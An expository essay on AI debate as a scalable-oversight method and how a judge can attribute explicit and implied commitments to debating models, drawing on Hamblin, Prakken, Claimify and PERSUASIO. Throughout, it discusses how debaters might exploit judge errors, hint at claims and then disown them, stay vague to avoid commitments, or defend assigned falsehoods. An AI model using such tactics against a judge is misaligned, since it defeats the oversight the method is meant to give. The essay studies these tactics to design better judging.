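# Attributing commitments to a debating AI from what it says and what it implies

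## Debate before a judge, and what it means to be committed to a claim

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two models argue over the answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the argument and picks the winner. The judge knows less about the question than the debaters do. Researchers consider debate an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at the task.

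The judge of such a debate must weigh the evidence and also decide what each debater has claimed. The second task is made harder by how much debaters leave unsaid. A debater may state a claim outright, hint at it, or rely on it without expressing it. If the opponent shows that the claim is false, this counts against the debater only if the debater had a commitment to it. A commitment is a claim that the judge can hold a debater to in the debate, whether or not it is true and whether or not the debater believes it. Attribution is the judge's decision that a debater has a given commitment.

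### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a simple game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following a plain-language instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

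The verdict also serves as a training reward. The models learn by self play, as the strongest Go programs do. A model debates a copy of itself and improves from its wins and losses. This training requires more debates than people could read, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, users can take the answer without a debate. The scheme depends on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a model that learns to win learns to answer honestly. But if judges make systematic errors, the model learns to exploit them instead.

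Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday destination. Alice says Alaska is best, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Suppose Alice had instead replied to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!" That would be a good contribution to a conversation between friends, but she would lose the debate game, because her answer was Alaska and Bali was a sufficient reply to it.

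Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural. Their reason is that a debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from this path only if each debater picks its best line and stays with it. So the original proposal already contains a rule about commitment, although they do not call it that.

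### Why a debate needs commitments

A mathematical example from the same work shows the mechanism and leaves almost nothing to interpretation. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. The judge cannot count them and can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime, so Alice must also say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range. Subtracting that number from her total gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on down to one number.

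Say Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six, and that four of them are no greater than 8, which is correct. These claims commit her to three primes between 9 and 16, though she never stated that number. Bob picks that range, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice says one prime is between 9 and 12, which leaves two between 13 and 16. Bob picks that range next, and she says one is 13 or 14, so the other must be 15 or 16. She has to choose, and the judge can see that neither is prime, because 15 is three times five and 16 is even. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty such steps. But the procedure fails if Alice may revise her total halfway through or disown a figure that follows from her others by subtraction.

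Irving and colleagues also measured how much it helps an honest player when a lying opponent must commit to a specific claim, in an experiment without language. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small image classifier, did not. The players took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in all, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. In one version the liar named its false digit at the start, while in the other it named nothing and won if the classifier chose any wrong digit. With four pixels, the honest player won 59.7% of games when the liar named nothing and 85.2% when it named a digit. With six pixels, the figures were 74.4% and 88.9%.

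The liar could choose any of the nine false digits in both versions, so it lost only the chance to change its lie as the players revealed pixels. This makes the comparison fairly clean, but the experiment is very different from a debate in English. The players were search algorithms that could check the judge's responses in advance, and the only commitment was to one of ten labels, so no judge could doubt what it was.

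Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe how commitments would work once debaters can talk. Two debaters disagree over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge may inspect a single pixel. One debater says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other replies that the patch is a collar on an otherwise white cat. Kovařík and Carey argue that such exchanges continue until a debater says something that contradicts its own answer, contradicts the commitments it took on in earlier arguments, or is specific enough for the judge to verify. In this example, the debaters might end up disagreeing over the colour of one pixel, which the judge would then inspect.

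The judge needs to know what each debater is committed to in order to identify contradictions and, less obviously, to verify claims. For example, the colour of a pixel can't by itself settle whether an image shows a dog or a cat. It decides the debate because one debater has used the pixel as evidence about the ear, and the ear as evidence that the animal is a dog, and the judge holds the debater to both inferences.

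Silence can also create a commitment. In a version of the cat-and-dog game that Irving and colleagues played informally with people, each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can win immediately by revealing that pixel. If he reveals no pixel, Irving and colleagues treat this as an admission that she is telling the truth.

Kovařík and Carey expect the need for consistency to favour an honest debater, who can look at the picture, while a liar who invents a collar has to keep every later invention compatible with it. This is reasonable, but they do not prove it. Their theorems concern a simpler game, in which debaters reveal one true feature of the world at a time and make no broader claims. In that game, N rounds of debate over a question that depends on N + 1 features can end in the largest possible error. Broader claims could save time, since "this is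 the dog's ear" covers many pixels at once and the opponent need only attack one of them.

To get this benefit, a debate needs "effect rules", as Kovařík and Carey call them, following the argumentation theorist Prakken. These rules specify how each new argument changes a debater's commitment store, the running list of claims to which the debater is committed. Software could apply some of the rules, but probably not the hard ones. Kovařík and Carey note that a designer can automatically forbid a debater to repeat the same string of words, but must rely on the judge to notice the same point in new words. Contradictions are also hard to detect automatically, because debaters rarely contradict themselves by adding "not" to an earlier sentence. Kovařík and Carey sketch a formal alternative, a Bayesian network (a graph of variables joined by probabilities) in which each argument would assert the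 value of a node and the links would relate the claims to one another. They doubt that it would be practical, because such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

### Commitment, belief and persuasion

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, as Irving and colleagues did with the digits, so that one debater has to defend the wrong answer. A debater with an assigned side takes on commitments it may not believe, much as a defence lawyer does, and the judge should still hold it to them.

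Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that debate research has tended to blur this distinction. They point out that lying requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false. A debater that argues for a wrong answer it believes is right is mistaken rather than lying, and may argue just as well as its opponent. A debater may also not believe the right answer it has been assigned.

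To separate the two, the experimenters asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered each question five times, and its most frequent answer was taken as its prior belief. The experimenters then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its stance. The models debated these before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some debates, a model first read a description of the judge and could then choose which side to defend. The experimenters had written the description to clash with the model's own view.

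The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge, so in this experiment even a freely chosen side mostly showed what the debater expected the judge to like, rather than what it believed. The debaters won more often when they argued in line with their measured beliefs. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, it rated the arguments against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who treated clarity and relevance as signs of sincerity would therefore often be wrong.

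These results are limited because Carro and colleagues counted a stable pattern of answers as belief and did not look inside the models. The questions also had no correct answers, and models did all the judging. Even by this loose standard of belief, neither the side a debater chose nor the quality of its argument reliably showed what it believed. But the debater was clearly committed throughout to the side it defended.

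Commitment is also independent of truth. Bob wins the prime-counting debate because Alice is committed to something false. If the judge charitably dropped her false figures from the record, Bob would have nothing to refute. Nor does commitment depend on persuasiveness. The judge must hold a debater even to a claim the judge finds wholly unconvincing, or a debater could escape the consequences of a bad argument by presenting it unconvincingly.

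### Where commitments come from

If commitments are not beliefs, what makes a debater committed to a claim? Philosophers and linguists have given different answers, with human speakers in mind.

In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" refers to what people must or may do. Each participant keeps a score of everyone's commitments and entitlements, an entitlement being, roughly, the right to make a claim. The significance of a remark is the change it makes to the score. Concepts work as rules, and a speaker who uses a concept becomes responsible for whatever the rules attach to it, so speakers can have commitments they have never noticed. Someone who says that the third of the month is a Tuesday is also committed to the seventeenth being a Tuesday, even if they have never thought about the seventeenth.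 Alice's commitment to there being three primes between 9 and 16 is of the same sort.

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, rejects Brandom's claim that commitment and entitlement are analogous to obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. He would rebuild the account on entitlements and on the commitments that speakers acknowledge. A debate judge who took the same view would give less weight to a consequence the debater hadn't noticed, until the debater had faced and accepted it. Cross-examination can bring this about.

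Another objection, made in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, is that the model lacks the resources to deal with speech acts that resemble assertion but carry varying degrees of commitment. Guesses and conjectures are natural examples. This matters in practice because debaters hedge a great deal. Irving and colleagues propose that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, the debaters should state their confidence in each, and that an opponent may then attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. A judge who recorded only whether each claim was asserted could not apply that rule.

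Degrees of certainty are central to the account of commitment that the linguists Morency, Oswald and de Saussure give in *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution* (2008). They define a speaker's actual commitment as a state of mind, which stays private, if only because the speaker may be lying. They therefore study how hearers attribute commitments to speakers. They argue that hearers do this in the same way as they work out what a speaker means, and that the result is a belief about the speaker that can be more or less certain.

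Morency and colleagues regard it as safe to attribute a commitment to a speaker who has said something explicitly. A speaker who says "Laszlo is German" cannot very well add that she is not telling anyone that this is true. But even explicit content takes some interpretation. For example, someone asked how Mary feels after her first year at university might answer, "She didn't get enough units and can't continue." The hearer has to infer from the context that "she" is Mary, that the units are course credits, that Mary cannot continue her studies, and that the shortage of units is the reason. Morency and colleagues still count all this as explicit because it only fills out the sentence that the speaker uttered.

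Implicit content is riskier to attribute. Laszlo says, "The garbage can is full again." Lucinda answers that she is too busy to take it out, and Laszlo protests that he was just pointing out that it is full. Lucinda had attributed a request to him by adding her own assumption about why he mentioned the garbage. Laszlo can therefore deny the request without contradicting anything he said. Morency and colleagues distinguish this denial from retraction, because a speaker cannot take back something he never did. They accept that implicit content can sometimes commit a speaker. Someone who asks at dinner whether a neighbour can pass the salt has asked for the salt, and would sound absurd denying it. On their account, a hearer should be about as sure of the commitment as of the least certain assumption needed to infer it.

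### Judging a speaker whose mind is closed

Brandom's account is attractive when a judge cannot inspect a model's beliefs, because the score depends on the debater's words and what follows from them. But someone has to know what follows, and the judge is by design the least informed party. The opponent can point out consequences, but it benefits from each one the judge accepts and may well produce some that do not follow. It is also unclear which consequences should count. Strictly speaking, anyone who asserts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, including theorems that nobody has yet proved. Holding a debater to a remote consequence seems fair only when someone can show the steps that lead to it.

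The account of Morency and colleagues carries over to models more easily than one might expect, because it already assumes that listeners have no access to the speaker's mind. But it also assumes there is a fact about what the speaker meant. Laszlo presumably knows whether he was asking Lucinda to take out the garbage. It is uncertain whether a model has such an intention behind each sentence, and its later denial would be poor evidence either way, because the model gains by escaping the commitment. Morency and colleagues also restrict their account to ordinary cooperative conversation, whereas debate is a zero-sum game in which a debater has a strong incentive to suggest something useful and then disown it when challenged.

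Irving and colleagues considered giving each debater access to the other's internal activations. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Only the debaters would see the activations, however, so the judge would still have to rely on their statements.

A judge probably needs something from both accounts. When a claim strictly follows from what a debater said, the debater's intentions don't matter, and Brandom's view is the right one to use. The prime-counting debate could not work otherwise. If a debater only suggested the claim, it doesn't follow logically from what they said, so the judge can only infer the commitment with more or less confidence, as Lucinda did.

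### The bridge

Suppose a debater must argue that people can use a bridge. It says, "The bridge is safe to cross because it passed its inspection last year."

The debater has stated that the bridge is safe to cross and that it passed its inspection last year. By saying "because", it has also offered the inspection result as a reason to believe the bridge is safe. These commitments are explicit, and the judge can take them directly from the sentence.

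A debater also takes on implied commitments when its words entail, presuppose or suggest something it did not state. For example, "The bridge passed its inspection last year" entails that somebody inspected the bridge last year, and the words "its inspection" presuppose this. The sentence also suggests, much less firmly, that the debater knows of no later inspection that the bridge failed.

Last year's pass is a good reason to cross the bridge today only if the inspection covered the faults that make a bridge dangerous and the bridge has not seriously deteriorated since. These two claims are unstated premises of the debater's argument. A judge who wants to examine them must first write them into the argument, a step known as reconstruction.

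## Recording what a debater has said

Even explicit commitments are hard to track over a whole debate, because a debater may add, narrow or withdraw claims. A judge who wants to hold a debater to what it has said therefore needs a record of which claims the debater is committed to at each point.

### Hamblin's commitment stores

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin described such a record in his book *Fallacies* (1970), where he tried to explain fallacies that formal logic cannot detect. Someone who begs the question, for example, assumes the conclusion they set out to prove, but the argument is still valid because every claim follows from itself. According to teaching notes on the book from McMaster University, Hamblin's solution was to extend logic to the conversations in which people argue. He called this formal dialectic, the study of dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein’s Influence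 On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010) quotes his definition of a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues".

Some rules of a dialectical system set what a speaker may say next, and others govern each speaker's commitment store. Hamblin could then explain begging the question as a breach of the game's rules. He described three such games: a medieval one, one modelled on Plato's early dialogues, and one he called a "Why-Because system with questions". In the Why-Because system, speakers can withdraw commitments as often as they like just by saying so, which makes it hard for an opponent to build a case on them.

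### Six moves and their effects

Other philosophers and, later, computer scientists built systems of the same kind. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) reviewed these systems and listed six common moves, with effect rules he considered uncontroversial. In the table below, *p* is any claim, *S* is a set of reasons, and *C* is the speaker's store before the move. The sign ∪ means that the speaker adds something to the store, and − means that the speaker removes something from it.

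| Move | What the speaker does | The speaker's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | asserts *p* | *C* ∪ {*p*} |
| why *p* | challenges *p* and asks for reasons | *C* |
| concede *p* | admits *p* | *C* ∪ {*p*} |
| retract *p* | declares that it is not, or no longer, committed to *p* | *C* − {*p*} |
| *p* since *S* | gives *S* as reasons for *p* | at least *C* ∪ *S* |
| question *p* | asks for the other participant's opinion on *p* | *C* |

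Prakken gives no effect rule for questions, so the last row assumes that asking one changes nothing. Each move changes only the speaker's store. The change depends only on the move and the store's previous contents, so in principle whoever keeps the record never has to reread the debate.

The rule for "since" sets only a minimum, because the systems differ. Some also add the conclusion *p* to the speaker's commitments. Others also commit the speaker to the claim that if *S* is true, then so is *p*.

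Suppose two models debate the bridge. The defender argues that it is safe to cross and this time gives two reasons.

| Move | Defender's store | Opponent's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defender, claim: "The bridge is safe to cross." | The bridge is safe to cross | Empty |
| 2. Opponent, why: "Why is it safe?" | The bridge is safe to cross | Empty |
| 3. Defender, since: "Because it passed its inspection last year and no ship has struck it this year." | The bridge is safe to cross; it passed its inspection last year; no ship has struck it this year | Empty |
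| 4. Opponent, concede: "It did pass its inspection." | The bridge is safe to cross; it passed its inspection last year; no ship has struck it this year | It passed its inspection last year |
| 5. Opponent, question: "Are you sure that no ship has struck it this year?" | The bridge is safe to cross; it passed its inspection last year; no ship has struck it this year | It passed its inspection last year |
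| 6. Defender, retract: "I withdraw what I said about ships." | The bridge is safe to cross; it passed its inspection last year | It passed its inspection last year |

Both stores now contain the inspection result, so neither debater can deny it without first retracting it. The defender is still committed to the bridge being safe, but has one reason left instead of two. The final stores don't show that the defender ever made a claim about ships. A judge who thinks this matters, perhaps because the claim was false and influenced the debate for several turns, also needs the transcript.

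The opponent never says that the bridge is unsafe. In the dialogues Prakken reviewed, a participant may doubt the other's claim without asserting the opposite. In an AI debate, each debater has its own answer, so the opponent's store should contain "The bridge is not safe to cross" from the start. Similarly, in a 1995 system by the argumentation theorists Walton and Krabbe, both players declare their initial assertions before the first move.

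Walton and Krabbe also kept assertions and concessions on separate lists. A player must defend an assertion when the other player challenges it, but need not defend a concession. This seems right in the bridge example. The opponent accepted the inspection result for the sake of argument, so it would be odd for the judge to demand proof of it from the opponent.

Mackenzie's 1979 system has a harsher rule, under which silence implies consent. When one participant makes a claim, it enters both participants' stores, and the hearer can remove it only by challenging it. Irving and colleagues treated an unchallenged pixel in much the same way. This is reasonable for pixels because a debater makes one small claim at a time. But a debater writing in English can make ten claims in a paragraph, and if a word limit leaves the opponent room to answer only three, Mackenzie's rule would commit the opponent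 to the other seven.

The systems also differ over contradictions. Prakken had earlier proposed a rule against any move that leaves the speaker's commitments inconsistent. Mackenzie instead lets the other participant point out an inconsistency and demand that the speaker resolve it. In Walton and Krabbe's system, a speaker cannot retract a claim that its remaining commitments still imply. That rule would have stopped Alice in the prime-counting debate from retracting her figure for the upper half of the range while keeping her total and her figure for the lower half.

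### From paragraphs to entries

In these formal systems, participants choose a move from a list and attach a claim to it, but language models write paragraphs. A person or another model must therefore split the paragraph into separate claims, restore each claim's context and qualifiers, and decide which move the debater was making.

Fact-checkers also need to turn text into claims that make sense on their own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a system that does this for chatbot answers. For each sentence in an answer, a language model decides whether it contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that can't be verified. Claimify then looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, a reader needs context to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year is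 next. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if readers would probably agree on the meaning, and otherwise drops the whole sentence.

Finally, the model splits the sentence into claims that stand alone and puts square brackets around any context it has inferred. If someone asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the chatbot writes "John has called for peace", Claimify may return "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The debater's sentence about the bridge might become "The [Mill Lane] bridge is safe to cross" and "The [Mill Lane] bridge passed its inspection [in 2025]". If the debater objects to an entry, the brackets would help a judge see whether the objection is to the debater's own words or to something the record-keeper added.

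Two of Claimify's rules would work badly in a debate. Claimify discards opinions and other claims that nobody can verify. In a debate about a moral dilemma, such as those Carro and colleagues used, this could remove the answer that the debater is defending. Claimify also discards ambiguous sentences, so a debater could avoid commitments by being vague. Asking the debater what it meant would be better.

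A record-keeper should also be slow to discard claims that seem irrelevant. Prakken gives the example of a witness who testifies that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and then whether the day was in the summer holiday, and the witness says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks whether all students are away in the summer. Neither answer seemed relevant to the suspect until that last question.

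Sometimes it is unclear whose claim a sentence contains. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John stresses how much executives supported him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, or the writer may have added that interpretation. A debater could similarly write, "The inspector praised the new cables, showing that the bridge is safe." If the inspector drew that conclusion, the debater is reporting an expert opinion. Otherwise the debater drew it and should defend it.

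Knowing when to stop splitting is also hard. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson chose not to score methods on how finely they split. In a debate, small entries help an opponent pick a claim to attack, but a store full of claims such as "The bridge exists" would be useless.

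#### How often extraction goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. They ran every method with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They measured how many extracted claims followed from the source sentence in its context, and how many of the sentence's verifiable pieces of information the claims covered. In a debate, extracting a claim that does not follow would lead to over-attribution, and missing a piece of information would lead to under-attribution.

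| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the source | Verifiable pieces covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Claimify almost never extracted a claim that the source did not support, but it missed about one in eight pieces of information. VeriScore extracted unsupported claims just as rarely but missed nearly half of the information. DnD missed the least but extracted many unsupported claims.

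Someone choosing a recording method for a debate would have to decide whether it is worse to attribute a claim the debater didn't make or to miss one it did. In a zero-sum game, the first error harms the debater and the second harms its opponent.

Missing context was a more common problem. From a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, a method might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker could then find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false. To measure such errors, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write the fullest version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on the original and full versions, and compared the verdicts. About 80.5% of Claimify's results were acceptable. In roughly 12% of cases, the missing context changed the verdict. In another 7% or 8%, evidence supported the short claim but not the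 full one. In a debate, an opponent could exploit missing context by refuting a claim about regulation in general that the debater never made.

Language models did most of this grading, though the researchers checked samples by hand and usually agreed with the grades. The study covers only one dataset and one model. Extraction may well be harder in a debate, because a debater, unlike a chatbot answering a question, has a reason to be evasive.

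### Verified quotation

Some of these errors disappear if the judge sees the original words. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used exact quotation in an early experiment on AI debate, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Each debater had three rounds of up to 150 words and could put passages from the story in quotation tags. Software compared each passage with the story and marked it verified if it matched exactly and unverified if not. The researchers instructed judges to trust only verified quotes.

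Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help from the debaters. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These results are for the whole procedure, so they do not measure how much the quotation check contributed.

The check guarantees only that the quoted words occur in the story. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody who has seen the cables believes that the bridge is safe." A debater could quote "the bridge is safe" and receive a verified mark. A quoted character may also be lying or mistaken, and the passage may be irrelevant to the question. The judge still has to decide what the debater is claiming by quoting it. The debater is at least committed to the passage being evidence for its answer, but not necessarily to the truth of what a character says.

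Khan and colleagues used software to check quotations from the story. The same software could check one debater's quotations of the other, since both would have the same transcript. A commitment store could also keep the debater's exact words beside each extracted claim, so the judge can see what the extraction changed.

### PERSUASIO

A judge cannot tell from an exact quotation whether the debater has made a new claim, conceded one or withdrawn one. Robinson, Williams and colleagues built a platform, PERSUASIO, to infer this from free text (*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, 2026). It applies Prakken's six moves and effect rules to debates between people, between models, and between a person and a model.

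A participant may write up to five sentences in a turn. For each sentence, a language model reads the two preceding turns and chooses one of the six labels. Further model calls update the speaker's store. If the label is "claim" or "since", a model checks whether the store already contains something similar, and the software adds the new material if not. If the label is "concede", a model checks whether the speaker has accepted one of the opponent's claims. If the label is "retract", a model identifies which stored claims the speaker has withdrawn, and the software removes them. A participant loses by conceding the opponent's initial claim or retracting its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

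#### Labelling the moves

Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling on 60 sentences, about ten for each move. They gave each sentence 20 times to each of three models: GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from about 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for a label combines how often the model is right when it uses that label with how many of the sentences that should get the label actually do. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the six labels.

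The models often confused "why" with "question". When Robinson and colleagues left out the "why" sentences, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. This confusion is less serious than it looks, because neither move changes a commitment store. But with both kinds of sentence left out, the score was still only 0.74 to 0.76, and the four remaining moves all change a store. A model that mistakes a concession for a claim, or misses a retraction, will record the debater's commitments incorrectly.

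Mislabelling a "why" question can also cause the reply to be mislabelled, because PERSUASIO labels a sentence that gives reasons as "since" only if it answers a challenge, and otherwise as "claim". Its instructions treat any sentence containing the word "why" as a challenge, but not everyone who asks why is disputing something. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025), which presents a dialogue game for medical experts, distinguishes someone who disputes a claim and wants a justification from someone who accepts it and wants an explanation. Someone who asks "Why did the inspectors close one lane?", for example, probably accepts that they did.

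The rule of one label per sentence is also a problem when a sentence both concedes and claims something. In an example of Prakken's, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag, and Olga replies in a single sentence that it does have an airbag but that this does not make it safe. PERSUASIO would record only the concession or only the claim, unless someone split the sentence first.

The test used only 60 sentences, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Robinson and colleagues report no similar test of the model calls that update the stores, and those calls could add errors even when the labels are right.

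#### The debates and their winners

The researchers ran 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The 22 participants were 13 computer science students and nine versions of the three models. Each model had a basic version, one that divided the work among several model calls, and one that could also look up examples of political arguments.

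Robinson and colleagues ranked the participants by the formal outcomes of these debates. They then made a second ranking from 9,702 judgements by 3,234 crowdworkers, who compared pairs of four-turn excerpts and said in which one a given speaker was more persuasive. All nine model versions came at the top of this second ranking. GPT-4o with the examples came first for persuasiveness but thirteenth by formal outcome. The student who came first by formal outcome was fifteenth for persuasiveness.

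Agreement between the two rankings was 0.410 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The rankings placed about 38% of pairs of participants in opposite orders. So a judge who goes by how persuasive a debater sounds will often disagree with one who goes by concessions and retractions.

It is less clear that the formal ranking shows who argued better, although Robinson and colleagues suggest that it does by calling it "logical" persuasiveness. The model debaters chose whether to concede or retract, so a model that did neither could avoid defeat however badly it argued. In the versions that used several model calls, the prompt for choosing sentences ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others and that a neutral adjudicator might reach different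 results. They also did no significance tests. The crowdworkers saw only short excerpts, whereas the formal outcomes came from whole debates.

PERSUASIO also differs from debate as a method of oversight because it has no less-informed judge who must choose an answer, and its political topic has no agreed correct answer. So although the experiment shows that software can keep commitment stores for free-text debates, with many errors in the labels, it does not show whether the stores would help a judge find the truth.

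### A dropped qualifier

Suppose the defender has claimed that the bridge is safe to cross and later writes, "The bridge is safe to cross on foot." Before storing the later sentence, PERSUASIO uses a model to check whether it is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments. The two sentences differ by only two words, so the model may well classify them as similar, and the software would then discard the later one. If the opponent then shows that the bridge would collapse under a lorry, a judge relying on the store would hold the defender to a broad claim that it had since narrowed.

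The opposite order leads to under-attribution. If "The bridge is safe to cross on foot" is already in the store and the defender then says that the bridge is safe for all traffic, the software may discard the broader claim. The defender could then avoid the lorry objection by pointing out that the broader claim is not in its store.

Elsewhere in their paper, Robinson and colleagues describe this check as testing whether the stored commitments already entail the new claim. A model that applied this stricter test correctly would keep the claim about all traffic, because a bridge's being safe to cross on foot does not entail that it is safe for lorries. But it would still discard the narrower claim in the first example, because a bridge that is safe to cross is safe to cross on foot.

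If the defender was correcting itself, the record should show a retraction followed by a new claim, but if it was only giving an example, the record should keep both claims. PERSUASIO applies the "retract" label only to explicit withdrawals, so it would probably miss this kind of correction. A safer design would store both sentences with their turn numbers and let the judge ask the defender which one it means to defend.

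### A missing link

When the defender answers "Why is it safe?" with "Because it passed its inspection last year", PERSUASIO stores the inspection result. It does not store the unstated premise that links this result to the bridge's safety. If the opponent concedes that the bridge passed, the weak point left is the assumption that a pass last year shows the bridge is safe today, but neither store contains this assumption for the opponent to attack.

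Oddly, the link between the reason and the conclusion may be recorded if the defender gives the reason without being challenged. If the defender had opened with "The bridge is safe to cross because it passed its inspection last year", the whole sentence would be a "claim" under PERSUASIO's instructions, since no challenge came before it. The software would then presumably store the whole sentence, including the "because".

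Mackenzie's system and Walton and Krabbe's avoid the gap by committing the speaker to the conditional, so Paul's argument about his car commits him to the claim that if it has an airbag, it is safe. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, Olga must then concede this conditional or challenge it. If she has already conceded that the car has an airbag and now concedes the conditional, her commitments imply that the car is safe, and she must accept that or retract one of them. If she challenges the conditional, Paul must defend it, even though he left it out of his argument.

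This makes the argument easier to examine, but it may commit Paul to too much. He may have meant only that an airbag makes a car safer, or that cars with airbags are usually safe, as Prakken suggests. A record-keeper could use Claimify's square brackets and enter "[If the bridge passed its inspection last year, it is safe to cross]" to show that the defender has not said this and may still object to the wording.

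## Inferring what a debater has implied

A commitment store that contains only a debater's sentences leaves out what those sentences entail, presuppose or suggest. The defender's sentence "The bridge passed its inspection last year" does all three. Linguists call such a suggestion a conversational implicature, and they test for each of the three relations differently. The tests matter to a judge because a debater can escape some implied commitments much more easily than others.

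### Entailment

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. We can test for this by joining the first claim to a denial of the second and checking whether the result contradicts itself. "The bridge passed its inspection last year, but it has never passed an inspection" is a contradiction, so the defender's sentence entails that the bridge has passed an inspection. "The bridge passed its inspection last year, but it is not safe to cross" may be surprising, but both halves could be true. So the sentence does not entail that the bridge is safe, even though the defender uses it to argue for that.

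The test also protects a debater from an opponent who exaggerates. Suppose the opponent insists that the defender, by citing the inspection, has claimed that inspectors examined every cable. The judge can try the sentence "The bridge passed its inspection last year, but the inspectors did not examine every cable." This sentence is not contradictory, so the opponent needs another reason to attribute the claim to the defender.

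### Consequences nobody has worked out

Suppose the defender makes four claims over several turns: the bridge can carry at most 40 tonnes, a loaded lorry weighs 9 tonnes, there are often five loaded lorries on the bridge at rush hour, and the bridge is safe at rush hour. Five loaded lorries weigh 45 tonnes, so the first three claims entail that rush-hour traffic often overloads the bridge, which seems to conflict with the fourth. Is the defender committed to this conclusion even though it never did the calculation?

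A set of claims is closed under consequence if it contains everything its members entail. If commitment stores are closed in this way, the defender became committed to the overload as soon as it had given all three figures, whether or not anyone noticed. Brandom's account of commitment has the same result. Full closure is appealing for oversight because a false claim may look harmless until someone works out its consequences. But no judge could write out such a store, since every claim has infinitely many consequences. In standard logic a contradiction also entails every claim, so a defender that contradicted itself once about lorries would be committed to claims that have nothing to do with lorries.

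A more modest rule would commit the defender only to what follows by obvious steps. Multiplying 9 by 5 and comparing the result with 40 surely counts. But many obvious steps together can lead to a conclusion that isn't obvious. In the prime-counting debate, each step is a simple subtraction, but together the steps lead from an enormous total to a claim about one number. One can divide most long proofs into similarly simple steps, so unless the rule limits the number of steps, it commits the defender to nearly as much as full closure does. Any limit would be arbitrary, and its effect would depend on how finely someone divided the argument. It is also unclear who has to find the steps obvious, since a step that is trivial for the debaters may be too hard for the judge to follow.

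The judge could instead wait for the opponent to point the consequence out. The opponent does the sum, and the defender must then accept the overload, withdraw one of its figures or find a mistake in the arithmetic. Mackenzie's system handles contradictions in roughly this way. The commitment store stays short, the opponent has a strong motive to search for consequences, and the judge only has to check one step at a time. But the defender escapes any consequence that the opponent misses or has no turn left to raise.

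Waiting seems the best rule for debate, except that the judge can immediately record consequences that follow directly from the meaning of a sentence. But the judge should remember a conflict even after the defender has resolved it. If withdrawing a figure erased the conflict from the record, a debater could invent figures freely and drop whichever ones its opponent caught.

A judge has reason to hold a debater to a consequence of its claims even if the debater could not have worked it out. If the consequence is false, at least one of the claims that entail it is false too, and the judge needs to know this even if the mistake was innocent. It would still be unfair to call the debater dishonest for implying something false that it could not have foreseen.

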